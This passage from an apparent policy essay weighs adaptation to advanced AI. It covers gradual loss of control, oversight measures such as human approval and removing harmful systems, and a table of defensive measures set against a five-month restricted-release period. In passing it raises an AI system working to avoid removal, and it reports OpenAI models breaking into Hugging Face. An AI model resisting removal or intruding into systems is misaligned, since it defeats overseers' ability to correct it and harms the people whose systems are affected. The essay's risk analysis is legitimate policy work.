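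Loss of control is the hardest case, and Helen Toner leaves it out of her argument for adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual form of it, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions because AI seems better at making them. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work until a system has proved trustworthy, requiring human approval for some decisions, and removing AI systems that do harm. These rules are sensible for institutions that still have a choice. They would be much weaker against a system more capable than its overseers that worked to avoid removal, because people might not be able to carry them out.

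Ordinary security would still help a little. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they used weaknesses that a human attacker could have used. A DNA supplier that checks its orders will check one placed by an AI system too. But these defences guard against particular actions, and nobody can list everything that a system more capable than people might try.

### Which measures need the delay

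A period of restricted access helps most with work that takes about as long as the restriction lasts. If a restriction lasts five months, roughly the recent lag in hacking capability, defenders who start on the first day can finish a three-month repair before attackers get the capability. A three-year replacement programme would still leave people exposed for 31 months, compared with 36 without the restriction. The times below are rough estimates.

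| Measure | Time to be ready | Value of a five-month restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws with the newest model | Weeks for well-staffed companies, much longer for volunteers | High, because defenders need the model before attackers have it |
| Tested backups and recovery drills | Weeks to months | High, though nobody needs the model to begin |
| Paying and recruiting maintainers | Months to a year | Moderate |
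| DNA screening for federally funded US buyers | October 2027 | Moderate, if the restriction covers biology |
| Stockpiles of respirators | A year or more | Moderate to low |
| Disease monitoring and vaccine factories | Years | Low |
| Replacing old systems in hospitals and utilities | Years | Low |

Only the first of these strictly depends on restricted access, because defenders need to use the model on their own software before attackers can. Governments can start the others today without waiting for a developer to withhold a model, and for the slowest ones an early start helps far more than a few extra months at the end. DNA screening is the most important case in between. If a developer finished a model this winter that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would have to withhold the model for about ten months before even the federal policy was fully in force, and that policy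 still wouldn't cover private buyers.
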